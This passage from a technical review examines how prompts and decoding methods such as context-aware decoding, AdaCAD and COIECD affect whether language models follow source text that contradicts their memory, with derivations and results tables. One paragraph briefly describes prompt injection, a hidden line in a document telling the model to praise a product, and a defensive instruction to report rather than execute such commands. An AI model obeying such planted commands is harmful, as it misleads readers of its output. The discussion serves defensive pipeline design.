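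The remaining corrections may occur because the prompt specifies where the model should get its facts, but not what it should do when one looks wrong. Stronger wording may not help. Sun and colleagues gave two small models three versions of their instructions, ranging from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Switching from the weakest version to the strongest raised Mistral-7B's average score over four tasks from 45.7 to 49.5, but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45.2 to 30.8.

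On the task of answering from the passage alone, Mistral-7B did slightly worse on plausible contradictions with the strongest version of the instruction (53.9) than with the weakest (57.8). The model scored only 44 to 46 on this task when the passage agreed with its memory, so it did not follow the pattern of the main results, which Sun and colleagues say held at every strength. The test is therefore weak evidence about conflict between passage and memory, but it shows that emphatic wording can make performance worse.

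### Asking what Bob said

An older approach changes the question instead of adding a rule. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the passage as a statement by a man called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

They reason that a factual question usually has one right answer, which a model can give from memory without reading the passage. Bob's opinion could be anything, so the model has to read what Bob said. The change also removes the conflict, in a sense, because a model may have learned that Lady Gaga performed at the 2017 Super Bowl but not who Bob thinks performed there. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether this is why the method works.

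They tested it on Natural Questions passages with swapped names, using only questions the model could answer from memory. The table gives Longpre and colleagues' memorisation ratio, which is lower when the model follows the passage more often. The models are text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Prompt | text-davinci-003 | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 44.6% |
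| Question ends "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| Instruction to read the information and answer | 17.7% | 20.2% |
| Bob's statement and opinion | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| Bob with the other two additions | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| The same, with worked examples that contain false facts | 3.0% | 5.2% |

The Bob prompt helped, but for text-davinci-003, adding "based on the given text" achieved most of the same reduction. The prompts did little harm when the passage was correct. The combined prompt lowered the share of answers containing the right name from 92.1% to 90.5%.

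The choice of worked examples mattered even more. Examples with false facts cut text-davinci-003's ratio to 7.0% without any change of wording, while examples from ordinary, accurate passages raised it from 35.2% to 53.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can answer the ordinary examples without reading the passage, so they don't teach it to use the passage. However, ordinary examples slightly lowered Llama-2's ratio, and examples with swapped references helped the GPT-4o grader that Lee and colleagues tested only a little.

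Attributing the passage to a speaker may work only if the question also refers to that speaker. Du and colleagues found that reports of somebody's belief influenced a model's answers less than commands or appeals to authority did. Adding "Bob said" to the passage but still asking who performed at the Super Bowl, rather than who Bob said performed, could therefore weaken the passage's influence.

A later test on a newer model was less favourable to the Bob prompt, although it measured something else. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) asked GPT-4o questions about Singapore government policies after removing the answers from the material it could consult, so the model should have declined to answer. With the Bob prompt, it declined 32% to 39% of the time, depending on how the system chose the material. A prompt that simply asked for citations did about as well, at 27% to 40%. A strict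 instruction to use only the context and decline otherwise reached 49% to 61%, but it had an advantage because it asked for exactly what the test measured. The study contained no false passages, so it doesn't show how well the Bob prompt prevents overrides in GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues left summarisation to future work, and the method would need care there because a summary of Bob's statement may say "Bob claims", the kind of hedge that Zahraei and colleagues count as unfaithful. The problem is worse in a fact-checking pipeline. Given the claim "Bob said that Curie won in 1906", the checker might verify whether Bob said it instead of whether Curie won then. The pipeline would have to remove Bob from each claim before checking it.

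### Repeating the passage or explaining the contradiction

A builder can also change how the prompt presents the source. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o expand each of their plausible contradictions with an explanation of why the passage's answer was right. Because the expanded passages were longer, they compared each one with the original passage repeated to about the same length.

Explanations helped most models when the task was to answer from the passage. They raised Qwen2.5-14B's exact-match score from 70.2 to 85.5 and Mistral-7B's from 28.5 to 42.2, although OLMo2-7B's fell from 48.9 to 47.2. When the task was to ignore the passage and answer from memory, explanations lowered every open model's score. Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 25.7 to 4.1 and Mistral-7B's from 18.4 to 6.4.

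Repetition helped models answer from the passage about as much as explanations did, or more. Sun and colleagues are less clear about how it affects tasks that depend on memory. They say in their results section that it interfered little with models' use of memory, but warn in their conclusion that it can harm these tasks.

They also examined errors in the two tasks where the model should report both answers. One task gives the model only the contradicting passage, and the other gives it a passage for each answer. The table shows the average share of each type of error.

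| Task | Contradicting passage | Only the remembered answer | Only the contradicting answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and memory | As written | 26.1% | 32.0% | 41.9% |
| | Repeated | 15.3% | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| | With explanation | 20.8% | 35.5% | 43.7% |
| Two passages | As written | 37.4% | 23.1% | 39.4% |
| | Repeated | 14.6% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| | With explanation | 35.7% | 23.2% | 41.1% |

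With two passages, repetition doubled the share of errors in which the model gave only the contradicting answer, while an explanation had almost no effect. Repetition also reduced the total number of errors, so the number of these one-sided answers rose by a smaller factor than their share in the table.

For a summariser, repeating the source is more practical than adding an explanation. To write an explanation, the builder would have to know in advance which statement conflicts with the model's memory, and the explanation might end up in the summary. Repetition doesn't require that knowledge, but it at least doubles the length of the input. Sun and colleagues tested it on questions about short passages, so its effect on summaries of long documents is unknown.

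### Which wording to use

The table compares the instructions that a builder is most likely to consider.

| Instruction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | Tested. Models still correct some names in summaries, but Yen found few overrides in splitting. |
| Use only the text | Tested. It roughly halved corrections in GPT-4.1's and GPT-4o's summaries. |
| Do not correct the text | Tested only in combination. Yen's passage-only instruction included it and did about as well as the neutral one. |
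| Report the text as written and list suspected errors separately | Not tested in any of these studies |
| Correct errors, or give the answer you believe | Tested. It causes many overrides in both splitting and question answering. |

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested question answering in five models, using 1,827 questions about events that predate the models' training cutoffs, each with a news-style passage supporting a false answer. One prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two disagreed. GPT-5.1 then gave the passage's answer 42.7% of the time and o4-mini 33.9%. A second prompt told the models to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or decline. GPT-5.1's rate rose to 74.8% and o4-mini's to 87.0%.

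Lai and Huang count this rise as a failure because they want true answers. For someone who wants a faithful summary, the same figures show that these two models departed from the passage far more often when they had permission to prefer memory. The other three models still followed the false passage about 80% of the time with that permission. The two prompts differ in several respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the permission.

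The second prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer. In one case, o4-mini declined to name the caucus that two members of the US Congress had tried to form, although the passage named it correctly. When the passage gave a false name, o4-mini repeated it. A summariser's prompt should therefore probably not ask the model to judge whether the source is trustworthy.

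Some instructions may allow the model to correct the source when the builder didn't intend that. "Write an accurate summary" could mean accurate to the document or accurate about the world, and "make sure all facts are correct" is closer to the second meaning. None of these studies tested such phrases, but "state what the document says, even where it is wrong" avoids the ambiguity and is just as easy to write.

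Telling the model to list suspected errors separately is the obvious choice for a pipeline that keeps and flags errors, but the effect is hard to predict. The list gives the model a place outside the summary for corrections. However, looking for errors also makes it compare the text with its memory, which might encourage overrides. The nearest evidence is from Sun and colleagues' task of giving both answers, where every model did worse when the passage contradicted its memory.

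Two separate calls would avoid the problem. In the first, the model produces the summary or the claims, with no instruction to look for errors. In the second, it lists statements in the source that look wrong. The search for errors then can't change the summary, though the pipeline has to process the source twice.

Whatever the wording, a team should compare it with the old prompt on its own altered documents, and the test has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

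n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) / 0.025² ≈ 900

altered facts for each prompt, and more if many of them come from the same document. With 50 altered facts, the expected difference is about one correction, which could easily be chance.

### When the source is wrong or hostile

A model that follows its source more closely also repeats more of the source's errors. This matters most when the output goes straight to a reader who wants the truth, as in most retrieval systems.

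Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured an extreme case in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and stated the misconception in the context. With a standard retrieval prompt, the model answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly.

In a separate test on 2,250 altered passages, telling the model to override the context when it conflicted with established facts raised accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. The gain was much larger on swapped names (58.4% to 79.3%) than on shifted dates (68.8% to 70.0%). Without any passage, the model got 44.7% right, so even the altered passages contained useful information, and discarding them would have lowered accuracy. Gemini also wrote the alterations, which may have affected the results.

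Chen and colleagues did better still, at 78.1%, by having the model state the passage's answer and its own answer separately, then compare them and decide. A pipeline that flags errors could use the same steps but report both answers instead of deciding between them.

Lai and Huang tried a prompt that warns of misleading passages and tells the model to put its own knowledge first. On 552 questions, GPT-5.1 had answered correctly with the first prompt but switched to the false answer with the second. The warning restored the correct answer on 546 of them, and accuracy on true passages stayed within one point of the first prompt's. The warning helped less with events after the training cutoff, because the model had no knowledge of its own to fall back on. On those questions, o4-mini still gave the false answer 75.2% of the time.

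A hostile document can also contain commands, such as a hidden line telling the model to praise a product. Sun and colleagues warn that making models follow their context blindly could increase this risk, known as prompt injection. Repeating the source would also repeat the attacker's text. The prompt can at least tell the model to describe any instructions it finds in the document and not carry them out. None of these studies tested how well that works, so a pipeline that reads documents from strangers should not rely on the prompt's wording alone.

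## Context-aware decoding, its gains and its costs

A model's memory influences the score of every token it might write next, however the prompt is worded. A developer who runs an open model can change those scores directly. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which runs the model twice for each new token, once with the source text in the prompt and once without it. CAD then raises the scores of tokens that the source makes more likely and lowers the scores of tokens that the model would have written anyway, without changing the model's weights.

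### Deriving the formula

Let c be the source text, x the rest of the prompt (the question or instruction) and y the next token. The model gives y a probability p(y | c, x) with the source and p(y | x) without it. Both probabilities also depend on the output written so far, which I omit from the notation.

The ratio p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) measures how much the source raises the token's probability. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between the source and the token. CAD multiplies the usual probability by this ratio, raised to a power α:

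p̃(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) · [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

Taking logarithms gives

log p̃(y) = (1 + α) log p(y | c, x) − α log p(y | x) + constant.

A token's log probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that run. Only differences between logits matter, so these numbers drop out. If z_c(y) is the logit with the source and z_m(y) the logit without it, the adjusted logit is

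z̃(y) = (1 + α) z_c(y) − α z_m(y).

The system turns these adjusted logits into probabilities in the usual way and picks a token. With α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for tests built around conflicts and α = 0.5 for summaries.

The builder has to decide what the second prompt contains. For a summary, it might be "Summarize the document in one sentence" with no document, followed by the words of the summary so far. The second run then shows how the model would continue the summary from memory and from what it has already written. If the builder leaves the document in the second prompt by mistake, the two sets of logits are identical and the formula returns the ordinary logits without raising an error.

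### A source that contradicts the model's memory

Suppose the passage gives 1906 as the year Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize, but the model learned 1903 in training. For simplicity, each year is one token and a third token stands for everything else.

| Token | Logit with the source | Logit without it | Adjusted logit, α = 0.5 | Adjusted logit, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 (stated) | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
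| 1903 (remembered) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary decoding, the year stated in the passage has a probability of 0.36 and the remembered year 0.59, so the model would probably override the passage. Context-aware decoding raises the stated year's probability to 0.66 at α = 0.5 and to 0.87 at α = 1.

The same arithmetic shows how large α has to be. If one token leads another by d_c with the source and by d_m without it, its adjusted lead is

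d_c + α(d_c − d_m).

The stated year's lead is −0.5 with the source and −3 without it, so context-aware decoding adjusts the lead to −0.5 + 2.5α, which is positive when α exceeds 0.2. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent threshold.

If the passage had already made 1906 the most probable year, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would have copied it correctly without CAD. CAD can therefore prevent an override only where the source has moved the scores toward the correct answer, but not far enough to make it the most probable. This means CAD offers little benefit for a model that already follows its sources.

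### A source that agrees with the model's memory

Now suppose the passage gives the correct year for Curie's first prize, 1903, and also mentions her second, in 1911. The model already knows the year of the first, so "1903" scores 5 with or without the passage. "1911" scores 3 with the passage, because it appears there, and 0 without it.

Ordinary decoding gives "1903", the correct year, a probability of 0.88. At α = 1, context-aware decoding gives "1903" an adjusted logit of 10 − 5 = 5 and "1911" an adjusted logit of 6 − 0 = 6. The probability of "1903" falls to 0.27, and the model writes "1911" instead. The adjusted logit of "1903" minus that of "1911" is 2 − 3α, so the error appears once α exceeds two-thirds.

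In effect, CAD penalises the right answer when the model would already have given it without the source. It favours whatever the source makes more likely, including words that don't answer the question. *ADACAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a passage about the CN Tower in Toronto. The question was how many steps the tower has, and CAD's answer began with Brendan Keenoy, a police officer who had climbed the stairs in 7 minutes and 52 seconds. A model would hardly ever produce that name without the passage, so CAD raises its probability a great deal.

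### The original results

Shi and colleagues tested eight models from four families, all from 2023 or earlier. The best-known result is for LLaMA-30B on NQ-Swap, where the share of answers that exactly matched the name in the altered passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The same model's score rose from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap, where the model is instructed to give a well-known saying an unusual ending, such as completing "Better late than" with "early". In this test, CAD removes the instruction from the second prompt, so the method can strengthen parts of a prompt other than documents.

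CAD also raised LLaMA-30B's score on the original, unaltered Natural Questions passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%. A model that gives the expected answer only 23.8% of the time when given the passage is bad at using passages in general or at answering in the expected form. Part of its gain on NQ-Swap therefore probably comes from improvement in these skills rather than from fewer overrides. The FLAN-T5 models had been trained to follow instructions, on data that included Natural Questions. The larger one already scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap without CAD. CAD raised that score to 77.1% but lowered its score on the unaltered passages from 85.5% to 82.5%.

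Shi and colleagues also say that the gain on conflict tests grows with model size, but their detailed results are less clear. On NQ-Swap, the 13-billion-parameter OPT model gained 18.1 points and the 30-billion-parameter model gained 14.3.

The summarisation experiments used two collections of news articles, CNN-DM and XSum, and two main measures. FactKB is a classifier that predicts whether a summary is faithful to its document, and ROUGE-L measures how much of a summary's wording matches a reference summary. With context-aware decoding (CAD), LLaMA-30B's FactKB score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN-DM and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum, and its ROUGE-L score rose on both. All eight models tested improved on both measures.

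One example is an obituary of the Irish actor Lally. Ordinary decoding called him a "Westminister actor" who died aged 82, but neither detail was in the article. With CAD, the summary mentioned two television series that the article named. This is an improvement, but the ordinary summary had added details rather than contradicted the article. Nobody had planted errors in these articles, so the summary results show that CAD reduces unsupported content but provide little evidence about overrides.

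### Xu's reproduction

Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the news tests with eight models of up to 11 billion parameters, using α = 0.3 for the main results. FactKB scores rose for six models on CNN-DM and for all eight on XSum, though one of those rises was only 0.1 points.

Xu also added two sets of query-focused summaries, which must answer a question using a document. One set comes from Debatepedia, an encyclopaedia of debates, and the other, PubMedQA, comes from biomedical research. The table gives averages over the eight models.

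| α | Debatepedia: ROUGE-L | Debatepedia: FactKB | PubMedQA: ROUGE-L | PubMedQA: FactKB | CNN-DM: ROUGE-L | CNN-DM: FactKB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 32.7 | 24.0 | 89.1 | 25.8 | 85.2 |
| 0.15 | 13.3 | 35.1 | 23.8 | 90.6 | 27.1 | 87.2 |
| 0.3 | 13.1 | 38.1 | 23.4 | 91.7 | 27.4 | 88.4 |
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 38.7 | 23.1 | 93.3 | 27.3 | 87.7 |

On the query-focused sets, a higher α made the summaries more faithful, as measured by FactKB, but less like the reference summaries. Xu suggests that these references are highly abstractive, meaning they use their own words, so staying close to the document's wording doesn't help to match them. Some models also had large losses that aren't visible in the averages. For example, ROUGE-L for the largest FLAN-T5 model fell from 18.6 to 14.5 on Debatepedia at α = 0.3.

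Models that were already faithful gained little. On PubMedQA, LLaMA-7B's FactKB score rose from 79.5 to 86.4, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's stayed at 97.5 and both FLAN-T5 models' scores fell slightly. For most of the models, Xu's appendix lists a PubMedQA prompt that includes the document in both runs. Using that prompt would have cancelled the adjustment, but these models' scores did change, so the listing is probably a misprint.

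### How much of the summary gain is less randomness?

Both studies sampled the tokens of their summaries from the model's probabilities, after excluding the least likely ones. CAD also makes this sampling less random. If the run without the source gives every token the same logit, the formula in effect multiplies the ordinary logits by 1 + α. At α = 0.5, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as likely. Summaries may then contain fewer odd details simply because the system picks fewer unlikely words.

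Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using greedy decoding throughout. They scored faithfulness with AlignScore and added TofuEval, a benchmark in which models summarise what meetings and interviews say about a given topic. The table shows scores without CAD and with CAD at α = 0.5.

| Model | CNN-DM | XSum | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 87.3 → 89.0 | 85.2 → 82.4 | 66.1 → 80.4 |
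| Llama3-8B | 90.3 → 91.4 | 83.7 → 86.9 | 68.2 → 83.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 91.4 → 91.0 | 85.3 → 84.3 | 76.7 → 83.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.8 → 90.6 | 58.8 → 84.9 | 63.1 → 67.6 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 88.2 → 88.5 | 82.4 → 86.5 | 78.6 → 79.9 |

On news articles, the effect was small or mixed for most of these models, with Mistral-7B the clear exception. On TofuEval, the three Llama base models gained 7 to 15 points, but Mistral-7B gained less than it did on news articles. The instruction-tuned model, the one most like those people use in pipelines, gained only 1.3 points. Its improvement came entirely from topics marginal to the conversation, where its score rose from 73.5 to 80.8, while its score on main topics fell slightly.

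CAD can also introduce new fabrications even when it raises the average score. In one TofuEval example, the summary with CAD copied a line about a budget report from a council meeting transcript, then continued the transcript with a speech by a city manager whom the source did not mention.

### Computing time and access to logits

Running the model twice costs less than twice the computation when the source is long, because the second run doesn't have to process it. Xu counts the operations as

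ordinary decoding: (|y| + |x| + |c|) · C

CAD: (2|y| + 2|x| + |c|) · C,

where |y|, |x| and |c| are the lengths in tokens of the output, the instruction and the source. C is the number of operations per token, roughly twice the number of parameters in the model. The formula assumes that the system stores its work on earlier tokens instead of repeating it.

For a 2,000-token report, a 50-token instruction and a 150-token summary, ordinary decoding processes 2,200 tokens and CAD processes 2,400, an increase of 9%. The increase is larger for a decomposer that works sentence by sentence. With 1,000 tokens of worked examples, a 30-token sentence and 60 tokens of claims, the total nearly doubles, from 1,090 to 2,150, because CAD processes the worked examples twice unless the system saves the result and reuses it.

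The delay is greater than you would expect from the operation count. Xu measured 0.042 seconds per token with ordinary decoding and 0.077 with CAD, on a single consumer graphics card (an RTX 3090) summarising CNN-DM articles. At those speeds, a 150-token summary takes 11.6 seconds with CAD instead of 6.3. CAD needs two runs of the model for each new token, and Xu's system did them one after the other. Running both at once is possible but uses more of the card's memory.

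CAD also needs the logits of the whole vocabulary from both runs, which it combines before choosing each token. Many commercial services return only the finished text. Wang and colleagues say this makes CAD difficult to use with GPT-4, and Jiang and colleagues mention GPT-4 and Claude. So in practice, CAD is an option for teams that run an open-weight model themselves. These studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect on current open models is unknown.

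### Harm on inputs without a conflict

CAD can lower accuracy when the source and the model's memory agree, even though the two runs should then give similar logits. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama3-70B. They had the model answer 500 questions from Natural Questions from memory, then wrote its answers into the passages so that source and memory always matched. Accuracy on these questions fell from 88.2% with greedy decoding to 64.0% with CAD. On passages with swapped names, CAD raised accuracy from 51.6% to 79.6%.

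They also compared the order of the 20 most likely tokens before and after the adjustment. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same, was 0.56 with a conflict and 0.57 without one. CAD thus reordered these tokens about as much when nothing needed to change as when there was a conflict. A passage affects the scores of many tokens besides the answer, and CAD amplifies all of these effects.

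Zhou and colleagues, who built ConflictKG, found similar damage on ordinary question sets. They set α to 1 and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding and with CAD.

| Model | NQ-Swap (conflict) | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 36.5 → 47.5 | 51.9 → 50.3 | 71.6 → 67.7 | 81.4 → 58.5 |
| Llama2-13B | 36.4 → 53.9 | 64.3 → 51.3 | 73.9 → 72.7 | 86.1 → 48.9 |
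| Llama3-8B | 47.2 → 56.0 | 67.4 → 51.0 | 87.2 → 72.6 | 88.6 → 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.6 → 48.1 | 58.8 → 52.6 | 67.5 → 25.2 | 75.3 → 23.3 |

CAD improved every model on NQ-Swap but made every model worse on the other three datasets, by about 20 percentage points on average. (The paper's text gives an average of 8.1%, which doesn't match its results.) CAD was also more sensitive to irrelevant text than greedy decoding. When Zhou and colleagues inserted noisy passages into 30% of ConflictKG, accuracy fell by 3.4% with CAD and 1.1% with greedy decoding.

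Jiang and colleagues found that at α = 1, Llama3-8B often failed to stop. When asked which country has the most pyramids, it correctly answered Sudan but went on copying the passage. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, turning "Alexander Fleming" into "Alexander" and "Greenland shark" into "Greenland". Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the high probability that Qwen gives to ending its answer when it has no source. But CAD's formula lowers the scores of tokens that are likely without the source, so this explanation seems backwards. A better one may be that CAD penalises "Fleming" because Qwen can complete "Alexander" with it from memory.

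Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or fragments of advertising. The formula allows this because it doesn't exclude tokens that are very unlikely with the source. Suppose a stray symbol has a logit of −2 with the source and −12 without it. At α = 1 its adjusted logit is −4 + 12 = 8, which is higher than the correct year's 5 in the example above, although the symbol's probability with the source was below one in a thousand. A builder could prevent this by considering only tokens that are reasonably likely with the source. Sampling limits applied after the adjustment don't help, because by then the symbol looks likely.

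Some of these losses are due to the format of the answers. Jiang and colleagues required an exact match, so they counted the long answer about Sudan as wrong, although a reader would accept it. But Zhou and colleagues also found large losses using GPT-4o's verdicts, which should depend less on format.

### How common conflicts would have to be

Whether CAD raises accuracy overall depends on how many inputs contain a conflict. Let q be that share, g the gain in accuracy on conflicting inputs and l the loss on the rest. CAD pays if

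q · g > (1 − q) · l, or q > l / (g + l).

Zhou and colleagues found that context-aware decoding (CAD) raised Llama3-8B's score by 8.8 points on NQ-Swap but lowered it by 16.4 on Natural Questions. With those results, CAD improves the average score only if more than about 65% of inputs (16.4 / 25.2) conflict with the model's memory.

Other results give very different thresholds.

| Model and study | Conflicting set | Other set | Gain | Loss | Break-even share |
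|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Zhou and colleagues | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions | 8.8 | 16.4 | 65% |
| Llama3-8B, Zhou and colleagues | ConflictKG, altered | ConflictKG, unaltered | 7.8 | 6.8 | 47% |
| Llama3-70B, Wang and colleagues | NQ-Swap | Passages matching memory | 28.0 | 24.2 | 46% |
| Llama3-8B, Wang and colleagues | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions | 30.1 | 8.7 | 22% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions | 10.3 | 0.8 | 8% |

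The first and fourth rows use the same model, question sets and α, but one gives 65% and the other 22%. The main known difference is that Wang and colleagues graded by exact match, while the other study used GPT-4o. On NQ-Swap, greedy decoding scored about the same in both studies, but CAD scored 56.0% with GPT-4o and 77.9% with exact match. Exact match is stricter, so it would usually give the lower score. GPT-4o may have rejected some faithful answers because they contradicted its own beliefs, as it did in the tests by Lee and colleagues. If so, the 65% is too high.

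The encouraging result in the last row depends on the choice of question set. The same instruction-tuned model lost 11.7 points on TriviaQA, which would put the threshold at 53%. CAD improved both Llama2 models on the altered and unaltered halves of ConflictKG, so they have no threshold. Mistral-7B did worse on both halves.

The formula weights all errors equally. A team that considers an override five times as harmful as another error could multiply g by 5, which lowers the first threshold from 65% to 27%. Doing so overstates CAD's benefit, because not every error it fixes on NQ-Swap is an override.

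Even the lower thresholds are hard to reach in ordinary use, because Augenstein's group found that conflicts are rare in real retrieved passages. Summaries are harder still, because CAD adjusts every token. If a 150-token summary reports one false date, the adjustment can prevent an override at only a few tokens and can do harm at all the others.

### Choosing α

A smaller α reduces the damage. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues first tested what each model knew by asking it each question in three wordings without a passage. They kept the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. For the questions it knew, they then supplied either a correct passage or one with a false answer.

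The researchers wanted models to resist the false passages, so they counted the remembered answer as correct. For a pipeline that should follow its source, the same figure measures how often the model overrides the source. The table shows both outcomes for 400 questions per model.

| α | Llama3-8B: right answer from a correct passage | Llama3-8B: overrides of a false passage | Mistral-7B: right answer from a correct passage | Mistral-7B: overrides of a false passage |
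|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.75% | 4.50% | 82.75% | 5.25% |
| 0.25 | 41.50% | 1.50% | 83.75% | 1.75% |
| 0.5 | 30.50% | 1.00% | 73.25% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 21.25% | 0.75% | 25.00% | 0.25% |

Context-aware decoding with α = 0.25 removed about two-thirds of the overrides in both models, and larger values removed few more. It did not lower Mistral-7B's score on correct passages, but it lowered Llama3-8B's by 23 points, partly because some right answers ran on too long. Both models had low override rates to begin with, so there was little room for improvement.

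CAD also did badly in the situation it was designed for, where the source is right and the model's memory is wrong. On such questions, Llama3-8B's exact-match score fell from 59.5% to 21.75% at α = 1, and the other three base models lost between about 20 and 64 points. Those three had scored at least 86% with greedy decoding, so CAD again had few errors to correct.

Tuning α for each kind of input doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wang and colleagues chose the best value for Llama3-8B on each of five ordinary question sets, using 500 validation examples for each. These values were 0.25 or 0.5, and CAD still scored 0.3 to 6.1 points below greedy decoding on all five sets. A single value has to work for inputs with and without conflicts, so later methods vary α from token to token.

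For a team whose policy is to follow the source, a better prompt is the first thing to try. It takes almost no effort, and in Yen's test a passage-only instruction left far fewer overrides than CAD, which only halved them. If overrides remain and the team runs its own model, it could try CAD with α at about 0.25. The test should include both altered and unaltered documents, and someone should read the outputs for cut-off names and repeated text, which the override rate doesn't measure.

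## Adaptive decoding and changes to attention heads

Context-aware decoding (CAD) adjusts every token with the same strength α, so it also disturbs tokens that need no correction. Later methods try to intervene only where the source and the model's memory seem to conflict. Most adjust the scores for the next token, as CAD does, while others change the attention heads that carry information from the source. None of them changes the model's weights, but some require training a small extra component first.

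### AdaCAD: a new strength for every token

Wang and colleagues introduced AdaCAD, which keeps CAD's formula but calculates α afresh for each token. It takes the model's probabilities with the source, P, and without it, Q, and sets

α = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. The result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no likely token in common.

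The rule works well on a passage that agrees with the model's memory. In the example with Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes, the correct year, 1903, has a probability of 0.88 with the passage and 0.99 without it. The divergence is only 0.05, so AdaCAD barely changes the scores and the model writes 1903, whereas with CAD at α = 1 it writes 1911.

AdaCAD does less well on the passage that dates the first prize to 1906. The model gives 1903 a probability of 0.59 with the passage and 0.91 without it, and the divergence, which AdaCAD uses as α, is 0.12. The model would write 1906 only if α were above 0.2, so it still overrides the passage with 1903. If the logit for 1903 without the passage were 6 instead of 3, α would rise to 0.23 and the model would write 1906.

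This happens because the divergence measures how much the source changes the model's predictions, not how much it contradicts what the model remembers. If a contradicting source barely changes those predictions, the divergence is small and so is the correction. With only two candidate answers, α can't exceed about 0.31 at a token where greedy decoding would choose the remembered answer.

The results are consistent with AdaCAD being a cautious method. With Llama3-70B, it raised accuracy on NQ-Swap by 11.2 points, which is 40% of CAD's gain. It lowered accuracy on passages rewritten to match the model's memory by 1.8 points, which is 7% of CAD's loss.

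AdaCAD made little difference overall on instruction-tuned models. Wang and colleagues tested four, and the average score over six question sets changed by −1.0 to +2.9 points. On NQ-Swap alone, two of the models gained about 7 points, one gained 1.6 and one lost 0.8.

For summaries, AdaCAD uses a minimum α of 0.3 because the divergence tends to be low for the first few tokens. With this minimum, Llama3-70B's AlignScore was 85.1 for meeting and interview summaries and 95.0 for CNN-DM news articles, compared with 83.9 and 91.0 for CAD. However, CAD ran at α = 0.5, so part of AdaCAD's lead may come from a milder correction rather than from adapting to each token. Like CAD's summary scores, these scores provide little evidence about overrides.

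### COIECD: a test for each candidate token

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, proposed COIECD, which decides separately for each candidate token whether to apply CAD. Let p_c(y) be the token's probability with the source and p_m(y) its probability without it. The score of the token is

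- log p_c(y) + α [log p_c(y) − log p_m(y)] if the test flags a conflict, and
- log p_m(y) + α [log p_c(y) − log p_m(y)] if it doesn't.

The first line is CAD. Yuan and colleagues recommend α = 1, which simplifies the second line to log p_c(y), or ordinary decoding.

The test starts from the token's information content, −log p_c(y), and subtracts the entropy of the model's predictions without the source. Entropy measures uncertainty and is low when one token dominates. A softmax then turns these differences into a distribution, and the test flags tokens at its two extremes. But the entropy is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a value proportional to 1/p_c(y). With the recommended settings, the printed formulas therefore flag a token in two cases:

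- At least two tokens have more than a quarter of the top token's probability, and this is one of them.
- The token is less than four times as likely as the least likely token in the vocabulary.

The first case matters most because it shows that the test detects whether the model is uncertain after reading the source, without comparing the source to memory. In the example with the wrong date, 1903 has a probability of 0.59 and 1906 has 0.36, so COIECD applies CAD to both and the model writes 1906. If the model were more confident, with 0.90 for 1903 and 0.08 for 1906, COIECD would leave the override in place.

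Yuan and colleagues split ordinary questions by whether the passage conflicted with the model's knowledge. With LLaMA2-13B on Natural Questions, COIECD raised accuracy on conflicting passages from 38.5% to 39.9% and lowered it on non-conflicting passages from 73.1% to 72.4%. CAD raised accuracy on conflicting passages slightly more, to 40.5%, but lowered it to 67.5% on non-conflicting ones.

COIECD's developers tested it only on question answering and, because the answers were short, left out a smoothing step meant for longer texts. This may be why it did badly on summaries when Wang and colleagues tried it. Llama3-70B's AlignScore fell from 91.4 to 85.5 on CNN-DM and from 85.3 to 73.8 on XSum.

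### DCRD: one decision for the whole input

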